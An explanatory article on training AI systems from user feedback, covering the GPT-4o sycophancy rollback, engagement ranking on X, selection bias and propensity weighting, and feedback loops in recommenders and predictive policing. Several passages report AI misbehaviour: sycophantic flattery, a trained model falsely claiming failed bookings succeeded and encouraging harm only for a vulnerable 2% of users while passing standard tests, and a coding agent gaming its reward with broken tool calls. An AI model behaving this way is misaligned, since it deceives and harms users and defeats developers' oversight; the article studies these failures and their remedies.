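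OpenAI builds such updates by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. This one included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI considered often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. OpenAI's explanation for the failure is that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses, so it probably amplified the shift. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

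The company called this an early assessment. It did not publish the weights or an experiment that removed one change at a time, so the thumbs signal plausibly contributed, but how much is unknown. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted earlier the same week, had given a simpler explanation, that the update focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report more definitely that the training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

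The update went through a review with several parts, and most of the results were good:

- Offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release tracked sycophancy, although the company's published guidelines for its models already discouraged it.
- In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily.
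- Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

The accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In either case, managers had to choose between good metrics and a few people's impressions. They launched the update because users had responded well, a decision OpenAI later called wrong.

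Like Composer's A/B tests, this one measured much the same thing as the reward, so it was a weak check on this fault. User approval also influenced which model OpenAI chose. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI made many candidate versions and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores, and one called HH stood out. Choosing the version that users like best favours flattery even if no reward in training does.

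OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users immediately complained in public about the model's absurd praise. By Sunday the company had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged at the time that this version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding.

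OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, add an optional trial stage with volunteers, and announce even subtle updates. The promise about blocking launches addresses the failure most directly, because some testers had noticed that something was wrong.

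### When a few users reward harm

Users may also approve of conversations that put them at risk. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic-led study, examined 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. It looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, or in which people left moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. The most common severe problem, a high potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of conversations that users had submitted with feedback, those with each of the three risks had above-average thumbs-up rates. Some people later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them.

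These correlations come from people who chose to give feedback. Sharma and colleagues note that the ratings may partly reflect users' real wish to defer to the chatbot. But training on the ratings would reinforce the behaviour whatever the reason.

A model may even learn to behave badly only with the people who reward it. Suppose a vulnerable share g of users gives one point for a harmful reply, and everyone else gives one point for a good reply. A model that always replies well earns 1 − g on average, one that always replies harmfully earns g, and one that gives each group what it rewards earns 1. If g is 2%, the averages are 0.98, 0.02 and 1. Targeting adds less reward when the vulnerable group is smaller, but it still adds some as long as the model can recognise the group's members.

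Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training produces this strategy. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. After each round of conversations, they tuned the model on the ratings with KTO, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

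In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. The users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, modelled on therapy, users wanted support for violence, theft or drug use, and the model learned to encourage them. The model developed both behaviours within a few rounds when every user rewarded them.

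The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. Background descriptions implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The model learned to give the 2% harmful encouragement and kept giving the rest appropriate advice. The effect persisted in a further test without the explicit hints about gullibility. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, presumably because their questions lacked the cues that set off the harmful replies.

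The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens in products. Simulated users rate more consistently than real ones, and real conversations may contain weaker clues about which users will reward which behaviour. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test with real users, and they say that one of their other settings, in which users tried something harmful and enjoyed it, is unrealistic.

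### Engagement in social media feeds

Social media companies mostly use implicit feedback. They rank posts by predicting whether a person will like, share, reply to or linger on them, and these actions can mean interest, annoyance or both.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared engagement with what people said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users of Twitter, now X. For each person they collected the first ten tweets from the engagement-based feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

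Users rated the engagement-based tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political tweets in that feed 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm also selected angrier tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and tweets with more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based feed. A developer who looked only at time spent would conclude that the ranking served users well, even though users rated its political tweets lower.

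Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the same platform more broadly in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In September and October 2024, 715 US users installed a browser extension that recorded the posts available from accounts they followed and the posts in their recommended "For You" feed. They also reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, achievement and caring. A language model labelled the values expressed in each post.

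The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings of the values match, −1 if they are opposite and 0 if they are unrelated. The posts of followed accounts had a correlation of 0.302 with users' own values, with no difference between Democrats and Republicans. The values that made the algorithm more likely to promote one of those posts had a correlation of −0.150. The party difference appears in the promotion of posts and in users' replies:

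| Correlation with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts users liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts users reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts users replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

A replication again found a difference between the parties, with −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans. There is therefore stronger evidence for a gap between the parties than for a mismatch among Republicans.

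Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. People often reply to argue, and the algorithm learns to show them more posts that provoke arguments. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but code that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. At that rate, if every other interaction counted as one like, replies would make up about two-thirds of the total weight. (The algorithm scores predicted interactions, not past ones, so this is only a rough guide.)

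The evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the evidence for the mismatch. The interaction data consisted of 961 events from 149 people, which implies only about 65 replies. Nobody changed the weight on replies to see how it affected the feed, a causal test that Epstein and colleagues call for. The party difference could also arise because the posts with the most engagement across X matched Republicans' values better, which may have given Democrats more disagreeable posts to react to. Epstein declined to speculate about the reason when speaking to 404 Media, a technology news site.

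X did not answer a request for comment, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, posted that the algorithm no longer favoured replies in this way. Bier said that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing "ragebait", and that angry replies had led to more of it. Bier also said that in July X gave the predictor a 15-fold boost for friends' posts, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but gave no supporting data. Bier had access to the system, and the statement supports the general explanation that replies spread ragebait, but it does not address why the parties differed.

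### How Composer gamed its reward

Composer, a coding agent that Cursor can retrain every five hours, learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Both relied on gaps in how Cursor turned user behaviour into a training signal.

Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained a broken call, but Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. This can happen because policy gradient training makes punished actions less likely, while discarded attempts have no effect. Since the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1, making punished actions less likely makes unpunished ones, such as broken calls, more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

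Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Under Tab's simplified reward, making a suggestion becomes the best choice once the user is likely enough to accept it. Composer's reward had no such threshold, and without a change to it, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the shift through monitoring and modified the reward.

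Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming the reward is a greater risk with real users than in simulation, but is also more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will object, so each attempt serves as a bug report. The researchers add that if the reward accurately captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

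That condition assumes the problem is already solved. Both of Composer's tricks worked because the reward did not capture what users wanted. The two cases also don't show that users caught either trick. Cursor found the excess of questions through its monitoring and does not say how it discovered the broken calls.

The GPT-4o update is better evidence that real users make gaming easier to catch. Within two days, users exposed flattery that OpenAI's tests had missed. But they did so through public complaints, after ratings and return visits in the A/B test had favoured the update. Flattery is also easy to notice. A traveller whose booking was falsely confirmed may give a thumbs-up and learn the truth at the airport, and if a model manipulates 2% of its users, the rest have nothing to report. Real users help when they can see the fault and the developer monitors something other than the reward.

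### Longer-term measures, stated preferences and counterweights

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. How much this helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction. Companies can easily record whether people keep using a product, but the sycophantic GPT-4o did well on daily return, and Meta chose hearts partly because they predicted retention. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe research by OpenAI and MIT, including a month-long study of 981 people in which the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. People who were already struggling may have used it more, but the result still gives reason to doubt that usage measures benefit.

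Asking people weeks later whether advice turned out well would be more informative, but the answers would be few and hard to trace to a single response. A company that updates its model every few hours also could not wait for them. Han and colleagues found that even retention was much harder to predict from individual responses than hearts were.

Stated preferences are quicker to collect. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed for each participant using the ten tweets they most wanted to see out of roughly 20 collected. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement-based feed. Most of the political improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced hostility without increasing exposure to the reader's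 own side. There were only about 20 tweets to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them, so neither result is strong evidence of what a full feed would look like.

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*) let people set the values they wanted their X feed to emphasise. The resulting order of posts was almost unrelated to the original, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, participants could tell the re-ranked feeds from the originals, though less easily when they combined several values. The experiments show that the controls work, but not whether people are better off with them. In Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Epstein cautions that such feeds could do little more than echo personal tastes.

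The study *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences, and enjoyed them more. But they felt better off with the ones based on their ideal preferences, and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. A company that judged the two by clicks or immediate enjoyment would pick the wrong one for both its users and its own business.

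For chatbots, asking people directly helps less, because a thumbs-up is already a stated preference, though one given without time to reflect or knowledge of the consequences. Even reflection may not solve the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend.

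The remaining option is to put a counterweight in the reward. OpenAI's primary reward already served as one until the other changes weakened it. Weighted sums carry this risk in general, because enough approval can make up for any loss of quality. Han and colleagues instead suggest a constraint that rewards hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. In the business-plan example, the developer could count approval and return visits only for replies that score at least 0.75 on the original reward. The flattering reply, at 0.70, would get no bonus, so the candid one would win regardless of the weights.

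A constraint on what a model learns from users can fail when the judge enforcing it doesn't recognise the harm. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, and it sometimes preferred the response with more potential to disempower the user. Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards in their simulations. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which made the harm harder to detect. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, and in the booking setting it stopped the model from falsely claiming success. But the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, and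 GPT-4o-mini often failed to remove those conversations.

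## Whose feedback is collected, and on what

Selection bias can make ratings misleading even when every rating is honest and user satisfaction is exactly what the developer wants to measure. The bias has three sources: users choose whether to react, the system selects what to show them and where on the page, and an active learner selects which examples people label. It distorts even a model trained only once, and repeated retraining can make the bias worse.

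### Who rates, and when

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used the company's internal coding assistant. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. These ratings came from only about 120 conversations, so at least two-thirds of the developers never gave one. The study left out anyone with ten or fewer requests, so even these fairly regular users seldom rated anything. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that users voted on 2.5% of 27,587 comments on a public website where an AI system reviews research papers. In Meta's chatbot, about 0.1% of messages receive a heart.

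There is less evidence on how raters differ from other users. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Daily users were more likely to give thumbs ratings, and people who had used AI tools before were more likely to write comments, though both associations were weak. Of 78 respondents who had not used any of the feedback features, 35% gave the most common reason, that they did not know about them. Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited partly through AI forums and do not claim that their sample of early adopters is representative. By July 2025 ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, according to Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, and their habits may differ.

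Whether people rate a reply also depends on when it comes in the conversation. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chatbots that play characters. Users often gave no thumbs-up when a chatbot asked a clarifying question, then gave one to the final answer. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore favoured wordy answers over useful questions. The ratio of positive to negative ratings also varied widely between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so the model could predict ratings from the kind of conversation instead of the quality of the reply.

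User satisfaction with ChatGPT appears to vary similarly by type of request. Chatterji and colleagues used a classifier to look for satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the user's next message after each reply. Good interactions outnumbered bad ones by more than seven to one in small talk, personal reflection and role-play, but by only 1.7 to one in requests involving images and other media. The ratios don't show whether ChatGPT is worse at media requests or users are more likely to complain about them.

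Developers also have to decide how to treat replies that get no feedback. Han and colleagues labelled replies with a heart as 1 and all others as 0, although most of the zeros came from people who had expressed no opinion. The resulting model sometimes penalised proper refusals, because users seldom give a heart to a refusal even when it is right. A lack of feedback can also be a good sign. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages and explains that satisfied users often just end the conversation.

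The design of the buttons also affects which feedback is collected. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) reports that many products ask for details only after a thumbs-down, so a complaint takes more effort than praise. No standard correction works for all these imbalances, because even their direction varies. On the paper-review website, 59% of votes were positive, while in the Google developers' follow-up messages, negative sentiment was about seven times as common as positive.

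### Recovering the true approval rate

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users and 800 of them are satisfied. If 2% of the satisfied users and 10% of the dissatisfied users rate it, it receives 16 approvals and 20 disapprovals. Only 44% of the ratings are approvals, although 80% of users are satisfied.

Let p₊ be the propensity of satisfied users to rate and p₋ that of dissatisfied users. Then

observed odds of approval = true odds × p₊ / p₋.

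The true odds are 4 to 1 and p₊/p₋ is one-fifth, so the observed odds are 0.8 to 1, which is 44%.

A worse product can score higher than a better one if p₊ and p₋ differ between products, though not if they are the same for every product. Suppose a second chatbot satisfies only 700 of its 1,000 users, but its conversations tend to end on a friendly note, so 5% of the satisfied users rate it. If 10% of the dissatisfied users still rate it, it gets 35 approvals and 30 disapprovals. Approvals then make up 54% of its ratings, compared with 44% for the first chatbot.

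Inverse propensity weighting corrects for this by dividing each observation by its probability of being observed. Statisticians have long used the method for surveys and missing data, and *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) brought it to recommender systems. Let rᵢ be 1 if user i is satisfied and 0 if not, let oᵢ be 1 if the user gives a rating and 0 if not, and let pᵢ be the probability that oᵢ is 1. With N users, the estimate is

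(1/N) × sum of oᵢrᵢ / pᵢ.

On average, oᵢ equals pᵢ, so oᵢ/pᵢ averages 1 and each term averages rᵢ. The whole expression therefore averages the true share of satisfied users. In the example, each approval counts as 1/0.02 = 50 users, so the 16 approvals stand for 800 of the 1,000 users, or 80%. Each disapproval counts as 1/0.10 = 10 users, so the 20 disapprovals stand for the 200 dissatisfied users. To train a model instead, a developer divides each example's loss by its propensity.

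The catch is that someone has to know the 2% and the 10%. These propensities depend on opinions that most users never expressed, and the log is compatible with very different values:

| Satisfied users | Share of them who rate | Dissatisfied users | Share of them who rate | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 2% | 200 | 10% | 16 up, 20 down |
| 444 | 3.6% | 556 | 3.6% | 16 up, 20 down |
| 200 | 8% | 800 | 2.5% | 16 up, 20 down |

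The log contains only the numbers of approvals and disapprovals, but there are three unknowns: the share of users who are satisfied, the chance that a satisfied user leaves a rating, and the chance that a dissatisfied user does. Without further assumptions, the developer can conclude only that between 1.6% and 98% of users are satisfied. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random" because the chance of a rating depends on the missing opinion itself. If it depended only on things the developer records, such as how often someone uses the product, the log would be enough to estimate the share of satisfied users.

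### Measuring the effect of position

Position bias is easier to correct. People look at the first search result more often than the tenth, so a click depends partly on where the result appeared. A common model assumes that

P(click) = P(the user looks at that position) × P(the result is relevant).

The first factor, the propensity, depends on the page rather than on anyone's opinion. A developer can measure it by shuffling the results for a small share of searches. As *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (2018) explains, shuffling makes the results in every position equally relevant on average, so any difference in clicks must come from the position.

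Suppose a search engine shuffles its results, and users click the result in first place 10% of the time and the one in fifth place 2% of the time. Users evidently look at first place five times as often, so a click in fifth place should count five times as much. Now suppose that in ordinary searches result A, always first, gets 80 clicks per 1,000 searches, and result B, always fifth, gets 30. B's clicks count as 150 against A's 80, so B should rank above A.

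Shuffling results puts poor ones at the top of the page for some users. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) disturbs the page less by swapping results from different ranks into first place at random. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) needs no extra randomisation because it uses logs from several ranking systems, which already place results in different positions. In *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search* (2018), Aslanyan and Porwal found that eBay search models with a correction for position did significantly better than one without. They measured this offline, on existing data, so the result does not establish that shoppers found things more easily.

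The model also assumes that people judge a result the same way wherever they see it, but some may click on the top result because they trust the ranking. Weighting also can't correct for a result that the system never shows, because its propensity is 0 and there is no feedback to weight. Chatbots have this problem with almost every message, since the user usually sees a single reply. Sharma and colleagues point out that they can't tell from their ratings of Claude how the same users would have rated other replies. A developer can collect this missing feedback by choosing at random among several candidate replies and logging the probability of each choice. This corrects for the part of the propensity that the system controls, but not for the user's decision to rate.

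### When propensities are small

Even with the right propensities, a weighted estimate can be very unstable. Its variance is

(1/N²) × sum of rᵢ²(1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ,

which grows as the propensities shrink. In the example, each approval represents 50 users. The number of approvals varies by about 4 from one group of 1,000 users to the next, and this moves the estimate by 20 percentage points. If 21 satisfied users happened to rate the chatbot instead of 16, the estimate would be 105%.

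An easy improvement is to divide by the total weight of all ratings, 800 + 200, rather than by the number of users. The result can't exceed 100%, and it varies much less. Another option is clipping, which raises every propensity below some floor to that floor. With a floor of 5%, each approval counts as 20 users instead of 50. This also makes the estimate vary less, but it introduces bias. Clipping makes sense when a few examples have extreme weights, but here it affects every approval.

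Doubly robust estimation combines the weights with a model that predicts each user's opinion, r̂ᵢ. The estimate is

(1/N) × sum of [ r̂ᵢ + oᵢ(rᵢ − r̂ᵢ) / pᵢ ].

It starts from the predictions and uses the weighted ratings only to correct their errors. Even a crude prediction makes the estimate vary less. If the developer predicts 0.7 for everyone, each approval adds 50 × 0.3 = 15 and each disapproval subtracts 10 × 0.7 = 7. The estimate is 0.7 + (16 × 15 − 20 × 7) / 1,000 = 80%, and it varies about a third as much as the simple weighted estimate.

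| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw share of approvals | 44% | 8 points |
| Weighted, divided by number of users | 80% | 20 points |
| Weighted, divided by total weight | about 80% | 5 points |
| Weighted, divided by number of users, clipped at 5% | 32% | 8 points |
| Doubly robust, with a guess of 0.7 | 80% | 7 points |

The method is called "doubly robust" because its estimate is guaranteed to be right on average if either the propensities or the predictions are right. But the guarantee for predictions assumes that, among users who look the same in the data, opinions do not affect who rates. Suppose the developer predicts 0.8, the true average, for everyone but wrongly assumes that every user has a 3.6% chance of rating. The formula then gives 44% again, because the ratings used to correct the prediction are biased.

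Better-calibrated propensities don't solve this either. Propensity estimates are well calibrated if, for instance, users rate about 10% of the examples with an estimated propensity of 10%. *Uncertainty Calibration for Counterfactual Propensity Estimation in Recommendation* (2023) found that estimates in recommenders were badly calibrated and that fixing this improved recommendations. But in the chatbot example, an estimate of 3.6% for every user is perfectly calibrated, because 36 of the 1,000 users rated the chatbot.

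### Examples chosen by an active learner

An active learner introduces a similar bias by choosing hard examples. Suppose a spam filter misclassifies 2% of clear emails and 30% of borderline ones, and 10% of all emails are borderline. Its true error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%. If half of the emails it selects for labelling are borderline, its error rate on the labelled emails is 16%. A developer who trains on these emails also gives borderline cases five times their natural share of the training data.

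In this case the developer can know the propensities, because the selection rule sets them. But ordinary inverse propensity weighting still doesn't work, because an active learner normally labels each example only once, so each choice shrinks the pool of unlabelled examples and changes the remaining probabilities. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) derives weights that account for this. At each step, the losses on examples that already have labels are left unweighted, while the loss on the new example, divided by its selection probability, estimates the total loss on all the examples that were unlabelled when it was chosen. Each step therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the average loss over the whole pool.

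A plain average of these estimates would give earlier choices more weight than later ones, even under random selection. To remove this effect, Farquhar and colleagues combine the steps so that the m-th example gets the weight

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [ 1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1 ],

where N is the number of examples in the pool, M is the number that will get labels, and q is the probability with which the learner chose this example at step m. Under random selection, q is 1/(N − m + 1), so the bracket is 0 and every weight is 1. Take a pool of 1,000 emails, of which 100 will get labels. If the first choice was ten times as likely as under random selection, its weight is 0.19. If it was half as likely, its weight is 1.90.

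The weights remove the bias only if every unlabelled example has some chance of selection. Basic uncertainty sampling fails this condition because it always picks the most uncertain example, so the others have a selection probability of 0. Farquhar and colleagues suggest either turning the learner's uncertainty scores into selection probabilities or making a purely random choice some fixed share of the time.

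In their experiments with linear regression, which fits a straight line, the corrected weights gave a line close to the one that labels for the whole pool would have produced. With neural networks that classified images of handwritten digits, the weights also removed the bias from the estimated loss. Surprisingly, though, the networks trained with them were no better, and usually slightly worse, than networks trained without correction.

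Farquhar and colleagues explain this by a second bias, overfitting. A flexible model fits its training examples more closely than new ones, so its training loss is too low. Choosing hard examples makes the loss on the labelled data too high. In the digit experiments the two errors were of similar size and partly cancelled out, so removing one left the other with nothing to offset it. Linear regression barely overfitted, so the second bias offset little of the first.

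Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the correction is more useful when a model is unlikely to overfit or when some categories are very rare. They also recommend it for testing a finished model, where overfitting to the labelled data is no longer an issue. For the spam filter, weighting corrects the misleading 16% to 4.8%. The evidence that the bias can help comes from small networks, with roughly 80,000 parameters in the main experiment, so it may not apply to large language models. They also checked 15 widely cited papers that used active learning with neural networks on images, and found that only two mentioned the bias and neither corrected it.

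### Surveys, random labels and reweighting

The most direct way to learn about silent users is to ask some of them. In the first chatbot example, 964 users gave no rating, and 784 of them, or 81%, were satisfied. If the developer picks 100 of the 964 at random and all of them answer, about 81 will say they are satisfied, which implies about 784 among all the silent users. Adding the 16 approvals gives an estimate of 800 satisfied users, with a standard deviation of about four percentage points. The developer can then estimate the missing propensities, 16/800 = 2% for satisfied users and 20/200 = 10% for dissatisfied users, and use them to weight the ordinary ratings in training. The developer will need to check these propensities again whenever the product or the rating button changes.

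This depends on people answering the survey. If 40% of the satisfied silent users respond but only 20% of the dissatisfied ones do, the survey will show 90% satisfaction among silent users. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) compared people who completed a survey about chatbots with people who answered only part of it. Of those who finished, 81% used chatbots daily, compared with 29% of the others. The two groups' satisfaction with ChatGPT did not differ significantly, but only 20 of the partial responders had rated it, too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

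A study can get a much higher response rate when its participants have agreed to give feedback. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) collected 96 feedback forms for 111 conversations, but it had only 11 participants. A consumer product that asked for feedback this often would annoy its users.

Developers can also label a small random share of the data, whether or not users reacted to it. In active learning, this means reserving part of the labeling budget for random examples. If a developer labels 1,000 examples and picks 100 of them at random, an estimate of a 5% error rate from those 100 will have a standard deviation of about two points. That is precise enough to detect a large bias but not a small one, and most of the 100 will be easy examples that teach the model little. With chatbots, paid reviewers can check whether an answer is correct, but not whether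 it satisfied the person who asked. They would also have to read private conversations. Chatterji and colleagues avoided this by having language models classify the messages, which introduced some classification errors.

A small random sample can make a large biased one more useful. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes methods that estimate propensities and predict missing ratings from the ordinary log, then adjust both models to fit a few unbiased ratings. These ratings add information about people who would not otherwise have given ratings, but there are usually few of them because they are expensive to collect.

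The easiest remedy is to reweight the feedback to match the user population. If daily users make up 20% of all users but give 60% of the ratings, each of their ratings gets a weight of 0.2/0.6 = ⅓, and each rating from anyone else gets a weight of 0.8/0.4 = 2. Nie and colleagues did something similar by sampling conversations to match target shares for features such as region, language and purpose. They deliberately set some targets that differed from actual traffic. For example, they capped each character at 3% of the conversations, however popular it was.

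Reweighting requires a decision about which population matters. If every message counts equally, the model will mostly learn from heavy users, but if every person counts equally, it will learn more from people who rarely use it. For part of their study, Chatterji and colleagues drew one sample in proportion to message volume and another with at most six messages per person. Both samples left out users who had opted out of training, and reweighting cannot correct for the absence of a group with no data.

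Reweighting also corrects only for differences between the groups the developer defined. Suppose that 80% of daily users and 80% of occasional users are satisfied, and that in both groups 2% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users give ratings. The approval rate among those ratings is then 44% in each group, so reweighting the groups doesn't change the overall rate.

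## How retraining on its own results narrows a system

When a developer retrains a model repeatedly, each biased version determines which data the next one gets, so a chance error early on can grow into a lasting bias that matches no user's preferences.

### Two equally good items

Suppose a website shows each visitor one of two articles, A or B, and visitors are equally likely to click on either one when they see it. Each article starts with one click, and the website picks A with a probability equal to A's share of all past clicks.

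The first new click is equally likely to go to A or B. If it goes to A, then A has two of the three clicks, and the site shows it two-thirds of the time. After two new clicks, A has gained both, one or neither, with a probability of one-third each. Likewise, after 1,000 new clicks, every split from 0–1,000 to 1,000–0 is equally likely. Each click moves the shares less as the total grows, so the shares settle. A's long-run share can be anything from 0 to 100%, and in half of all runs one article ends up with more than three-quarters of the clicks.

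Mathematicians call this model a Pólya urn, after a version in which someone draws a coloured ball from an urn, then puts it back with another of the same colour. The long-run share is a random draw from a Beta(a, b) distribution, where a and b are the starting counts. Larger starting counts make the result less arbitrary. The chance that one article ends up with more than three-quarters of the clicks is 50% if both start with one click, but about 2% if both start with ten.

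If a site always shows whichever of two articles has more clicks, the first click breaks the tie and no later visitor sees the other article.

Now suppose the site picks an article at random for a fixed share ε of visitors and chooses in proportion to past clicks for the rest. If A's current share of clicks is x, the next click goes to A with probability (1 − ε)x + ε/2. This is less than x when x is above one-half and more than x when x is below one-half, so A's share drifts towards 50%.

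| How the site chooses | A's long-run share, no random exposure | A's long-run share, 10% random exposure |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to past clicks | anything from 0 to 100% | 50% |
| Always the leader | 0 or 100% | 5% or 95% |

The drift to 50% is slow. The expected distance from 50% shrinks roughly as n^(−ε), where n is the number of clicks, so when ε is 10%, halving the distance takes about a thousand times as many clicks. If A gets 80 of the first 100 clicks, its expected share after 100,000 clicks is still about 65%.

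Random exposure is more useful if the developer analyses its results separately. Out of 10,000 visitors, about 1,000 see a randomly chosen article, so A and B are each shown to about 500. If 20% of them click, each article gets about 100 clicks, and the developer can see that the two are equally good whatever their overall totals.

### Patrols and recorded crime

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols, and the patrols then add to the records. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues modelled this process as an urn. Each day, one officer visits one of two areas, chosen with probability equal to its share of recorded incidents, and records crime only there. The stated goal is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

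If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols is random, as in the example of the two articles. If the rates differ even slightly, say 10% and 11%, the area with more crime eventually gets all the patrols, although a split in proportion to crime would give it 52%. This can take a long time. At these rates, doubling the ratio of the two areas' records takes about a thousand times as many records, and until then chance differences in the early records affect the split more than the real difference in crime.

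Dropping old records speeds up the process, because the total stops growing and new records keep their influence. Ensign and colleagues simulated an urn that lost an average of 1% of its records a day, using data on Oakland, California, assembled by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. They compared the neighbourhood with the most recorded incidents, 609, with a randomly chosen one that had 7. Based on public health surveys, the first had an estimated 3.69 drug crimes a day and the second 2.36. The first should therefore have received 61% of the patrols, but its share approached 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

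Crimes that residents report do not depend on where the officer goes, so they weaken the loop. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, and residents report crime at its true rate, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first neighbourhood about 66% of the patrols. This is much closer to 61%, but still too high.

They also propose a correction that leaves the software unchanged. If one area has a 90% chance of a visit and the other has a 10% chance, the department discards 90% of the incidents that officers discover in the first area and 10% of those they discover in the second. With equal crime rates, the two areas then contribute equal numbers of records on average, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. This is inverse propensity weighting done by deleting records instead of weighting them. In this example it deletes 82% of discovered incidents, and the share rises as patrols become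 more uneven.

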